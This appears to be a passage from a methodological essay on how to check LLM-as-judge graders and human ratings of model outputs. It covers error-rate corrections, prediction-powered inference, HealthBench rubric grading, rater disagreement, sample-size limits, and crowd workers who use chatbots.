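The grader was inconsistent about whether the answer was correct in the first two cases, and about whether the model had attempted the question in the others.

Having the model grade each answer ten times finds borderline cases with little human work, because people only need to read the answers whose grades differ. It cannot find mistakes that the model makes every time, because the ten grades then agree.

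Haas and colleagues rewrote the prompt to deal with these cases. The grader now ignores anything beyond the direct answer, and a list of guesses counts as not attempted unless the model finally picks one. They also added acceptable ranges to numerical reference answers. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference changed from 8,282 to anything between 8,199 and 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 went from incorrect to correct. The new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

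Some of the ranges are wide. A question that asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 now accepts some answers that are off by more than 100,000 in either direction. Such a range makes the grader more consistent, but whether it makes the grades more accurate depends on what the question was meant to test. The paper does not compare the revised grader with human verdicts.

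### A favourable result on short answers

In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short answers by GPT-4o and by Gemini 2.5 Flash itself on five datasets of mathematics, factual questions and reading comprehension. Two people then checked 400 of the answers against the reference answers without seeing Gemini's grades.

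The grader agreed with one person on 98.8% of the answers (Cohen's kappa 0.97) and with the other on 96.2% (0.93). The two people agreed with each other on 97.5% (0.95), so the grader agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. It did no worse on GPT-4o's answers than on Gemini's, so there was no sign that it favoured its own answers.

The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, presumably as judged by the grader. This is sensible, because a strong model would otherwise supply very few incorrect answers to check, but it also raises kappa. If a person overturned 3.75% of the grader's "correct" verdicts and 3.75% of its "incorrect" ones, kappa would be about 0.93 in this sample, but about 0.82 in one where the grader marked 90% of the answers as correct.

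### Counting both kinds of mistake

Longer answers are harder to grade. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions people had sent to the government about South Korean fire-safety law. The National Fire Agency's official replies served as reference answers. GPT-4o graded an answer 1 if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive" compared with the official reply, and 0 otherwise.

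To check the grader, two of the researchers rated answers that GPT-4o had also written. They had the official reply and the relevant laws in front of them, and their kappa was 0.88. A confusion matrix shows how the grader's verdicts line up with the human ones:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
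| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the grader wrongly failed twelve times as many answers as it wrongly passed. As a result, GPT-4o's score was almost ten points too low.

Two rates describe the mistakes separately. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it fails:

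sensitivity = 61.2 / 72.0 = 0.85

specificity = 27.1 / 28.0 = 0.97

Chae and colleagues give two explanations for why the grader wrongly failed some answers. In one place they say it rejects answers that are true but not specific enough. In their discussion of individual cases, they say it mostly rejects answers with more detail than a brief official reply. Both could be true, because the prompt combines correctness and completeness in a single verdict, and a grader may treat any mismatch with the reference as a fault. The few answers it wrongly passed were generic and left out something essential, such as the ministry responsible.

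### Correcting a pass rate

Once the two rates are known, simple algebra can remove the bias from a score. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests, which miss some patients and wrongly flag some healthy people, so the share of positive tests differs from the share of people who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978.

Let θ be the true share of correct answers, *p* the share that the grader passes, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The grader passes a share *Se* of the correct answers and a share 1 − *Sp* of the incorrect ones, so

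*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ)(1 − *Sp*).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Suppose the fire-safety grader now passes 50% of a new system's answers. Using the unrounded specificity of 0.968, the corrected share is

(0.50 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.468 / 0.818, or about 57%.

Chae and colleagues report uncorrected scores. Correcting them would raise the best result, 59% for GPT-4o when it had all the relevant laws, to about 68%. This would narrow the gap they describe between the model's answers and the official ones.

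If the grader has the same error rates on two systems, the difference between their graded scores is the true difference multiplied by the denominator, 0.818. A true difference of ten points therefore shrinks to 8.2 points, though the better system still ranks first.

The correction makes the result less precise because it divides the sampling error by 0.818 and adds the uncertainty of the two rates. Suppose the grader judged 1,000 of the new system's answers, and the two rates came from 200 human-checked answers, 144 correct and 56 incorrect. The 95% confidence interval around the corrected score of 57% is then about six points either way. The interval around the uncorrected score of 50% would be only three points either way, but centred on the wrong value.

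The formula can give impossible results, such as a negative share of correct answers if this grader passed 2% of a weak system's answers, or a share above 100% if it passed 90% of a strong system's. Chance can cause this when the true share is close to 0% or 100%. Otherwise, it is a sign that the error rates used in the formula do not apply to the new system.

The correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new system's answers as on those that people checked, and the main danger is that this assumption is false. In the fire-safety study, whether the grader accepted a correct answer depended on how detailed it was, and systems differ a lot in how much detail they give. If sensitivity on the new system were 0.95 instead of 0.85, the corrected share would be 51%, and if it were 0.75, the share would be 65%. An error of this size would be much larger than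 the sampling error and could not be detected from the formula.

### Prediction-powered inference

It is safer to have people check some of the new system's own answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small sample of human-checked answers with a large number of model verdicts. The method applies to many statistics and is easy to follow for a simple average.

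Let the grader judge *N* answers, and let *f* be 1 when it passes an answer and 0 when it fails one. For a separate random sample of *n* answers from the same system, collect both the grader's verdict *f* and a human verdict *y*. The estimate is

θ = (mean of *f* over the *N* answers) + (mean of *y* − *f* over the *n* answers).

The first part is the grader's score. The second part measures, on the human-checked sample, how far that score is from the human one, and adds the difference back. The 95% confidence interval is

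θ ± 1.96 × √(Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*).

Suppose the grader passes 500 of 1,000 answers. People and the grader both judge another 200, of which the grader wrongly fails 18 and wrongly passes 2. The correction is (18 − 2)/200, or 8 percentage points, so the estimate is 58%. The variance of the grader's verdicts, *f*, is 0.25, and the variance of the human verdicts minus the grader's, *y* − *f*, is 0.0936, which gives a 95% interval of ±5.3 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give ±6.8 points. Matching the combined estimate would take about 340 human verdicts, so using the grader saves about 140.

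The gain depends on the variance of *y* − *f*. When the grader is usually right, most of these differences are zero, and a small sample is enough to estimate their average. If the grader is so poor that the differences vary more than the human verdicts do, the estimate is less precise than one made without the grader. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the grader a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well its verdicts track the human ones.

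Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method does not assume that error rates carry over from another system, but it needs a new random sample of human-checked answers for each system. If people check only the answers that looked doubtful, such as those on which the grader changed its verdict, the correction will be far too large for the rest. Both methods treat the human verdict as the truth, so any human mistakes also affect the corrected score.

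### How many human labels a grader can save

Even free and unlimited model verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed only so far. With the best possible weight, the variance of the combined estimate is 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. Matching the precision of the combined estimate with human labels alone would therefore take 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many. In the fire-safety study ρ is about 0.76, so 100 human labels combined with model verdicts could give the same precision as about 230 human labels alone.

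In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

To see why this limit arises, suppose a strong model answers 95% of questions correctly, and a grader judges its answers correctly 95% of the time. The grader then makes as many mistakes as the model it is checking. At best, it catches every wrong answer but also fails an equal number of right ones, so half of the failures it reports are false. In that case ρ² is 0.47, and each human label combined with the grader's verdicts is worth 1.9 human labels used alone. If the grader's mistakes are distributed in any other way, each label is worth less.

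This limit doesn't apply to the fire-safety grader, because 88% of its verdicts were right, while only 72% of the answers were correct. Reference answers help because a grader can be more accurate at comparing two texts than at answering the question itself. The models people most want to evaluate are new ones that are better than any available grader, and the limit matters most for these models when the questions have no reference answers.

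### Grading against a rubric

Many useful questions have no single right answer. A person who describes chest pain to a chatbot may need an explanation, a warning and a telephone number, and doctors could word a good reply in many ways. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, therefore contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation.

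Each criterion has a point value, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for an error or a danger. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and judges only whether the answer meets that criterion. The score for the conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of all the positive points. If the positive criteria are worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and an answer meets the first and the third but also a negative one worth −8, it scores (10 + 3 − 8)/20, or 0.25.

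Negative criteria are easy to get backwards. If a criterion says that the answer is too wordy, the grader must return "not met" for a concise answer. Two of the examples in the prompt cover negative criteria.

To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. In 77% of the judgements, the physician marked the criterion as met. A grader that marked every criterion as met would therefore agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

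Macro F1 is a measure that does not reward this. For each label, F1 compares the cases on which grader and physician both chose that label with the cases on which only one of them did:

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + only grader + only physician).

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The grader that marks everything as met has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44. In the fire-safety study, F1 was 0.91 for "correct" and 0.82 for "incorrect", so macro F1 was 0.87.

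GPT-4.1, the official HealthBench grader, scored 0.709. That is much lower than the fire-safety figure, but the physicians did not agree much with each other either. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) ran the same check on an open-weight grader, Gemma-4-31B. It scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 when each was compared with the others who had judged the same case.

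### When physicians disagree

Usually only two physicians judged each case in HealthBench, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If 77% of all labels are "met", two people labelling at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.4, far below the 0.95 that Chauhan and colleagues found for short answers.

To find the source of the disagreement, Borgohain and Mariathas split the variance of the met/not-met labels into a part that depends on the physician, a part that depends on the criterion, and a remainder. The physician accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and the remainder was 81.8%. Differences in how strict physicians are, therefore, are not the main cause of the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a point.

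They interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance as noise in how physicians react to particular cases. But their model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes differences that the physicians agree about, such as one answer being good and another bad. When pairs of physicians disagree 22% of the time, disagreement contributes half of that, 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, which is still a lot but clearly less than 81.8%.

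Very little predicted which cases physicians would disagree on. Medical specialty, answer length and a numerical representation of the whole text were nearly useless. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test cases could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although even missing context explained only about 3% of the variance.

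Another approach is to settle the disagreements between human raters before testing the grader. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians judged answers against the criteria, and a group that included physicians resolved their disagreements. Against these final labels, nine grader configurations using current models had a macro F1 between 0.795 and 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the two physicians against each other. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored highest, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest.

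The two figures use different standards, so we can't conclude from them that all nine graders are better than a physician. Against the same final labels, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than every grader. But this comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because the final labels are mostly their own. A fair test would need a third physician who had no part in making the labels.

### A different grader gives a different score

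Two graders can agree with physicians about equally well and still give quite different scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two open-weight models grade the HealthBench answers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and compared their scores with those OpenAI had published.

| Grader | All of HealthBench | Hard conversations | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
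| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The GPT-4.1 scores come from a separate run by OpenAI, so the answers were different. The other two graders judged the same answers, but their scores still differ by 9.4 points on the full benchmark and almost 16 on the hard conversations.

Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the full benchmark but stricter on the general criteria. Its leniency is in the criteria written for individual conversations, where its scores differ most from GPT-4.1's. The physicians' check covers only the general criteria, so Gemma's macro F1 of 0.698 is little evidence of how well it grades the conversation-specific ones.

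Comparisons made under one grader depend less on which grader is used. When Hisada and colleagues repeated part of their study with a second grader, the average difference between two versions of the rubric was almost the same, 0.035 instead of 0.036. But even comparisons can change with the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had models choose the better of two answers to medical cases, and compared EuroLLM-9B with a version they had trained further on medical data. The new version won 34% of the comparisons under one grader, 51% under another and 71% under a third.

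Longer answers can also earn more points, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Further training by the same researchers raised the HealthBench score of another model, Apertus-70B, from 39.4 to 49.3, but made its answers more than 50% longer. After a standard adjustment for length, the gain was 4.6 points instead of about 10.

A grader can also apply a rubric correctly when the rubric itself is wrong. Hisada and colleagues first translated the criteria without adapting them. In one conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric gave points for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers earned them, although most correctly told the user to call 119, the Japanese number. After the researchers adapted the criterion, 48 of the 54 earned the points. More than a third of the problems they corrected were already in the original rubrics, such as negative points for sound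 first-aid advice. Checking the grader's verdicts on such criteria would not reveal the fault, because the grader applied them correctly.

### Two graders that agree

Human labels are expensive, so researchers sometimes compare two models instead. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade more than four million answers to factual questions. It agreed with a grader built on GPT-5 98.2% of the time, and they conclude that their results do not depend on which model grades the answers.

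That conclusion is fair, but it is not evidence that the grades are correct. When two graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half of 1.8%, or 0.9%. The comparison sets no upper limit, because both could be wrong on any number of the answers where they agree.

Shared mistakes are quite likely when both graders see the same reference answer. When cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions at the stage where they checked for ambiguity and conflicting sources. If the reference answer to such a question is wrong, competent graders will all mark a correct reply as incorrect.

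In a small check by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, one clinician read 60 items from an early version of their medical training data and rejected ten. The two models that screened the data caught only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations. Ten faulty items are too few for a reliable rate, but comparing the two models with each other would not have revealed the errors that both missed.

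### Errors that cancel in a total

A model can misgrade individual exam questions and still get the total right. Suppose a student deserves 8, 6 and 9 points on three questions, and the model awards 11, 3 and 9. The total is 23 either way. The errors may not matter for the final mark, but the student gets misleading feedback, and a teacher who compares only totals will think the model made no errors.

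Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues warn about this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two university exams. In the first, a computer vision exam, two people graded each of 570 students on a 35-point scale. The total from the best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the mean of the two human totals by 1.64 points on average, compared with 2.61 points between the two people.

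Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between two human graders is a lenient standard for a model compared with their average, because averaging removes some of their noise. If all graders made independent errors of the same size, a third person would differ from the average of the first two by about 0.87 times as much as they differ from each other, or 2.26 points. The best Gemini result is well below both figures. GPT-5.5, at 2.43, is below the difference between the two graders but above the 2.26 points expected of a third person. On a stricter test in the paper, it is level with a human grader.

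A bias in the prompt can also offset a bias in the model. The researchers added three sentences telling the model to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit if the code does not run. On the computer vision exam, this ruined the grading of 14 of the 17 open-weight models, three of which gave almost everyone zero. On the second exam, in machine learning, the same sentences made seven of the 17 more accurate. Most of the models had been too generous on that exam, and the harsh instruction happened to offset that generosity.

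Even a large error in the totals may not show how a model misgraded the answers. Under the harsh prompt, GLM-4-32B gave 273 of the 570 students zero on the first question, while Gemma-3-27B gave none of them zero. Yet GLM's average error in the total was smaller, at 9.66 points compared with Gemma's 11.55. In two runs where the researchers read the explanations for such zeros, 20% of the explanations in one run and 43% in the other listed partial credit that the student should have received.

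## Human ratings of the model's work

When a model writes questions or long answers, researchers usually ask people to rate a sample of them, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and publish the average. How to read that average depends on which items people rated, who the raters were and what they knew about the items.

### Choosing the items and the raters

Human raters usually check a random sample of the model's work. In *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 94,145 conversations with ChatGPT by topic and type of task. They gave a random sample of 100 to three graduate students who had not helped develop the method.

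A random sample may contain few items of a rare kind, so some researchers sample each kind separately. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, a study of whether chatbots give different advice to people with different Chilean names. Two other models scored the advice, and people checked those scores on 198 answers, sampled by topic and type of user. All 198 came from GPT-4o mini, so the check covers only one of the three chatbots in the study.

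If rare items make up more of the sample than of the dataset, the results need weighting. Suppose arithmetic questions are 10% of a dataset but half of the sample, and raters find 70% of them valid, compared with 95% of the rest. The unweighted average is 82.5%, while the correct figure for the dataset is 92.5%.

A study's authors know the specification best, but they also have an interest in the result. Four of the five raters in the Chilean study were authors. The fifth agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another, and Abeliuk and colleagues found no evidence that the authors' involvement had inflated agreement. But they measured agreement with correlations, which would stay the same if every author scored one point too high, so their finding does not rule out lenient scoring by the authors.

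Crowd workers have no such interest, but they need screening. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, selected eight Mechanical Turk workers and collected 12,600 judgements from them. Subject experts cost more and can catch factual errors that other raters would miss, but the chemists in *ChemExplain* approved some questions even though they had not chosen the reference answer themselves.

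### Whether raters know that a model wrote the item

Raters may judge the same text differently if they think a person wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people compared a human's rephrasing of a text with an AI's. Without labels, they preferred the AI version 51.2% of the time. When the researchers falsely labelled the AI version "Human Generated", that share rose to 68.4%.

Other evidence is weaker. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect of labels on ratings of short stories, which averaged 4.72 when labelled as human and 4.52 when labelled as AI. With about 85 readers per label, however, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. Neither study used question-answer items, but it still makes sense to hide the author from raters because doing so takes almost no effort.

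Researchers can also assign the labels independently of who really wrote each item, which separates the effect of the label from the quality of the text. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* did this with exam questions. It also measured test-takers' performance and found that the AI-generated questions were much easier than the human-written ones but about as good at separating strong from weak candidates.

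Hiding a question's author from raters only works if they can't guess who wrote it. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators correctly identified the author of exam questions 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations*, raters scored how far they agreed that each question was AI-generated. The average was 3.00 for experts' questions, 3.03 for questions GPT-4 had modelled on existing ones, and 3.35 for its novel questions, so raters may have had some idea which questions were novel. The novel questions also received the lowest quality ratings, 3.23 against 3.46 for the experts' questions. It is hard to tell whether raters scored them lower because they suspected AI or became suspicious because the questions were weaker.

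### What a Likert mean hides

A Likert rating is a score on a short ordered scale. Very different datasets can have the same mean rating. A dataset with 80 items scored 5 and 20 scored 1 has a mean of 4.2, and so does one with 20 items scored 5 and 80 scored 4, but only the first contains unusable items. Publishing the number of items at each score shows the difference.

In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the three students who checked GPT-4's labels scored their correctness as 0 (incorrect), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct). The mean was 1.76, and the paper reports that none of the 100 samples was incorrect. If no score was 0, then 24% of the scores were "partly correct".

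Raters also use scales differently. Suppose one rater gives a typical item 3.5 and another gives it 4.5. If the strict rater sees mostly human-written items and the lenient one sees mostly model-written items, the model's items will score up to one point higher on average, even if they are no better. Giving every rater the same mix of items prevents this. Researchers can also subtract each rater's average from their scores, but this doesn't show whether two raters who both gave a 3 had the same fault in mind.

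Ratings of good models tend to cluster at the top of the scale, which does not distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one. Wadhwa and colleagues asked crowd workers whether answers to questions about news articles were complete, or were missing minor, major or all relevant information. The workers rated 81% of GPT-4's answers complete, compared with 70% of human experts' answers and 67% of answers overall.

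### What raters rewarded in reading-comprehension items

A single quality rating also combines several qualities, and raters decide for themselves how much each one matters. Säuberli and Clematide (2024) show how this can lose information in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*. They used ten German news texts for language learners, each with three multiple-choice questions from the original course, and had GPT-4 and Llama 2 each write three more per text.

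Six native speakers, all students or recent graduates, worked through every text in two stages. They first saw the questions from one of the three sources without the text and guessed which answer options were correct. They then read the text, answered the questions from all three sources, and rated each from 1 (unusable) to 5 (perfect). The instructions listed five criteria:

- The question refers to the content of the text.
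- It is comprehensible and grammatical.
- It has an unambiguous answer.
- Answering it takes no outside knowledge.
- Nobody could answer it from general knowledge without reading the text.

GPT-4's questions received the top rating 84 times out of 180, considerably more often than the human-written ones. But the answers to human-written questions were the hardest to guess, partly because more of those questions asked about the text itself, such as its topic or what it said on some point. GPT-4 more often asked about news events, which people may already know about.

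Säuberli and Clematide measured how much the text helped raters by subtracting their accuracy without it from their accuracy with it. The difference was 29 percentage points for human-written questions, 26 for GPT-4's and 19 for Llama 2's. The gap between the first two is well within the margin of error, so GPT-4's questions may test reading about as well as the human-written ones, but they do not have the clear lead they had in the ratings.

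Higher-rated questions tended to be ones that people answered correctly after reading the text, but the ratings had no clear relationship to how easy the questions were to guess. Säuberli and Clematide conclude that raters cared more about whether a question could be answered than whether it could be guessed, even though both were on the list.

The procedure may have contributed to this, because each person had tried to guess the answers to only a third of the questions. For the rest, they had to imagine how hard the question would have been without the text they had just read. An unclear question is much easier to notice, since it causes trouble as soon as someone tries to answer it.

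Raters who answer the questions presumably can't see the answer key, so an item with a wrong key could still get a 5. Wrong keys were the most common reason people's answers did not match the key after they had read the text, especially for Llama 2's questions.

### Using explanations to put ratings on one scale

Wadhwa and colleagues tried to recover some of the information that a short rating scale loses. They had five crowd workers rate each answer, explain their rating, and mark the sentences in the article that the answer should have covered. In one case, some workers noted that the answer did not mention that sherpas might not return, but the five disagreed about whether the missing information was minor or major.

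GPT-4 then turned each rating into a score from 0 to 100. It received the article, the worker's label, the explanation and the marked sentences, with instructions to score the answer on the basis of this feedback. A rubric set the deductions:

| What the worker found | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Complete answer | 0 |
| Missing minor details | 5 to 30 |
| Missing a major part | At least 40, and more than 50 if less than half of the correct information was there |
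| Nothing correct, only marginally relevant information | 70 |
| Nothing correct, although the article has the answer | 100 |

To test this, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 ratings. The next table shows how many points different methods were from the experts' average.

| Method | All 145 ratings | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores of 100, 70, 30 and 0 | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
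| GPT-4 without the rubric | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| Each label's average GPT-4 score | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

The rubric clearly helps. The individual explanations matter less than one might expect, because replacing each rating with the average score GPT-4 gave its label works almost as well as using them. For "missing major", both sets of fixed scores had lower error than Wadhwa and colleagues' method, although they write that their method consistently had the lowest. The experts also differed most on that label, by 13 to 22 points depending on the pair.

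Averaging ratings on a four-point scale treats the steps between them as equal, which would put "missing minor" at 67 and "missing major" at 33. GPT-4's averages for these ratings were 79 and 51, so equal steps would make flawed answers look worse than the workers' explanations suggest.

Rescaling did not make the workers agree more. The rank correlation between pairs was 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as a good result, since they wanted to keep real differences of opinion. Rescaling also could not change most of the ratings, because it leaves "complete" at 100 and "missing all" at 0, and these two labels make up 85% of the total. For the same reason, it can't separate the many answers rated "complete".

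### How much a small sample can show

Many validation samples contain about 100 items. If raters find no errors in 100 random items, the true error rate may still be about 3%. Let *e* be the true error rate. The chance of finding no errors in *n* items is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and for *n* = 100 this falls to 5% when

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.030.

When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. Ouyang and colleagues found no incorrect labels in a sample of 100, so the limit is 3%, or about 2,800 of the 94,145 labels.

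When raters do find errors, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true rate. With *p* as the share of valid items in the sample and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

If 93 of 100 sampled items are valid, the interval runs from 86.3% to 96.6%. In a dataset of 10,000 items, that means between about 340 and 1,370 invalid ones. The size of the dataset hardly affects the interval as long as the sample is a small part of the dataset. Halving the interval's width requires a sample roughly four times as large.

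Comparing two models requires even larger samples. If 93 of 100 items from one model are valid and 88 of 100 from another, the difference is five percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight.

Adding raters does not make up for having too few items. The 180 ratings of GPT-4's reading questions came from six people who each rated the same 30 questions about ten texts. Treating the ratings as 180 independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is.

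The interval also assumes that the raters are right. In Tang and Qu's study of grammar-test labels, a single person caught only 47% of the unsupported ones. If a rater who catches bad items at that rate rejects 7 of 100, and all seven rejections are justified, the sample probably contains about 15 bad items. This is a bigger problem than the sampling error, and a larger sample would not fix it.

A small sample can still show whether a fuller check is worthwhile. In *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write questions about the likely consequences of invented news events, such as a footballer's transfer. They read 100 of the questions and answers and found about 85% accurate (interval 77% to 91%). They describe this as high quality, but they had people check every test question twice and removed any that the annotators disagreed about or marked as incorrect.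 The training questions did not get this check. If the 85% applies to them too, almost 800 of the 5,242 are faulty.

### Comparing a model with the raters' average

Some papers report that a model agrees with people more than people agree with one another. This can happen simply because the researchers compare the model with the average of several people's ratings, which is less noisy than one person's.

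In the Chilean study, three people rated each of the 198 answers from 1 to 5 for how technical and how helpful it was. The model that scored technicality had a rank correlation of 0.557 with the average of the three ratings, while the correlation between pairs of raters was 0.307. For helpfulness, the figures were 0.423 and 0.147. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that the model's correlations were likely higher because the human ratings were averaged.

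A formula shows how much of the gap averaging can explain. Let *r* be the correlation between two people and *c* the correlation between the model and one person. If all raters are about equally reliable, the correlation between the model and the average of *k* people is

*c* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

The formula is for ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which the paper also reports. With three raters and *r* = 0.342, averaging their ratings raises the model's correlation by a factor of 1.33. Dividing the correlation by this factor estimates how well the model agrees with a single person.

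| Pearson correlation | Technicality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Model and average of three people | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| One person and another | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Model and one person (estimated) | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Noise-free rater and average of three people (estimated) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Averaging explains more than half of the gap. The model still seems to agree with a person somewhat better than another person does, perhaps because its scores contain less random noise. But the researchers tried both models on both qualities and reported whichever matched the human ratings better, which makes the agreement look slightly stronger than it is.

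The last row of the table is for a hypothetical rater who perfectly follows whatever the three people have in common. The models fall well short of that, so a model can exceed the agreement between two people without capturing everything they agree on. People agreed so little on helpfulness that even the average of three ratings is a poor standard.

A fairer comparison treats the model as one more rater. Säuberli and Clematide had GPT-4 answer the reading questions and calculated Cohen's kappa between GPT-4 and each person, which averaged 0.72. Each person's average kappa with the other five ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, so GPT-4 was near the top of the human range. Every kappa compared two individual raters, so GPT-4 did not benefit from being compared with averaged ratings.

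### Raters who use language models

All of this assumes the ratings come from people. Paid online raters can paste an item into a chatbot and copy its rating, and recent estimates of how often they do something like this vary widely.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who did paid studies on Prolific and used ChatGPT at least weekly. They then matched the times of the chats to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions, and this share did not detectably increase over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases. The published figures imply that even these 21 used it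 in only about 6% of their submissions.

The true rate among these workers could be higher, because three-quarters of them also used other chatbots, and the researchers did not have those histories. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, since not everyone there uses ChatGPT every week.

Studies that ask for written answers flag more participants. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke data from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they probably had not typed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, mostly for copying and pasting. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure could be anywhere from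 3% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance.

Fully automated participants still seem rare. Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that his company's researchers tested 5,200 participants on ten platforms and detected AI agents at a rate of 1% or less on every platform except Mechanical Turk, where the rate was 16%. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), those on Mechanical Turk were probably older scripted bots. Prolific has an obvious interest in these results.

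This matters because researchers often use the same platforms to check model annotators. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, most commonly to evaluate model outputs, in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100, 47 had used Mechanical Turk and 44 had noticed model-written responses in their data.

A rater who asks a chatbot may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the item. Tang and Qu's models caught only 9% to 20% of unsupported labels. As a rough estimate, the share of bad labels caught would stay near 47% if such models supplied 1% of ratings, but would fall to about 20% if they supplied 84%. Agreement among the raters would probably also rise, because several of them would be passing on answers from the same few models, and the data would look more reliable.

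Workers can use AI on rating tasks too, even though these involve no writing. In the ChatGPT histories, about half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

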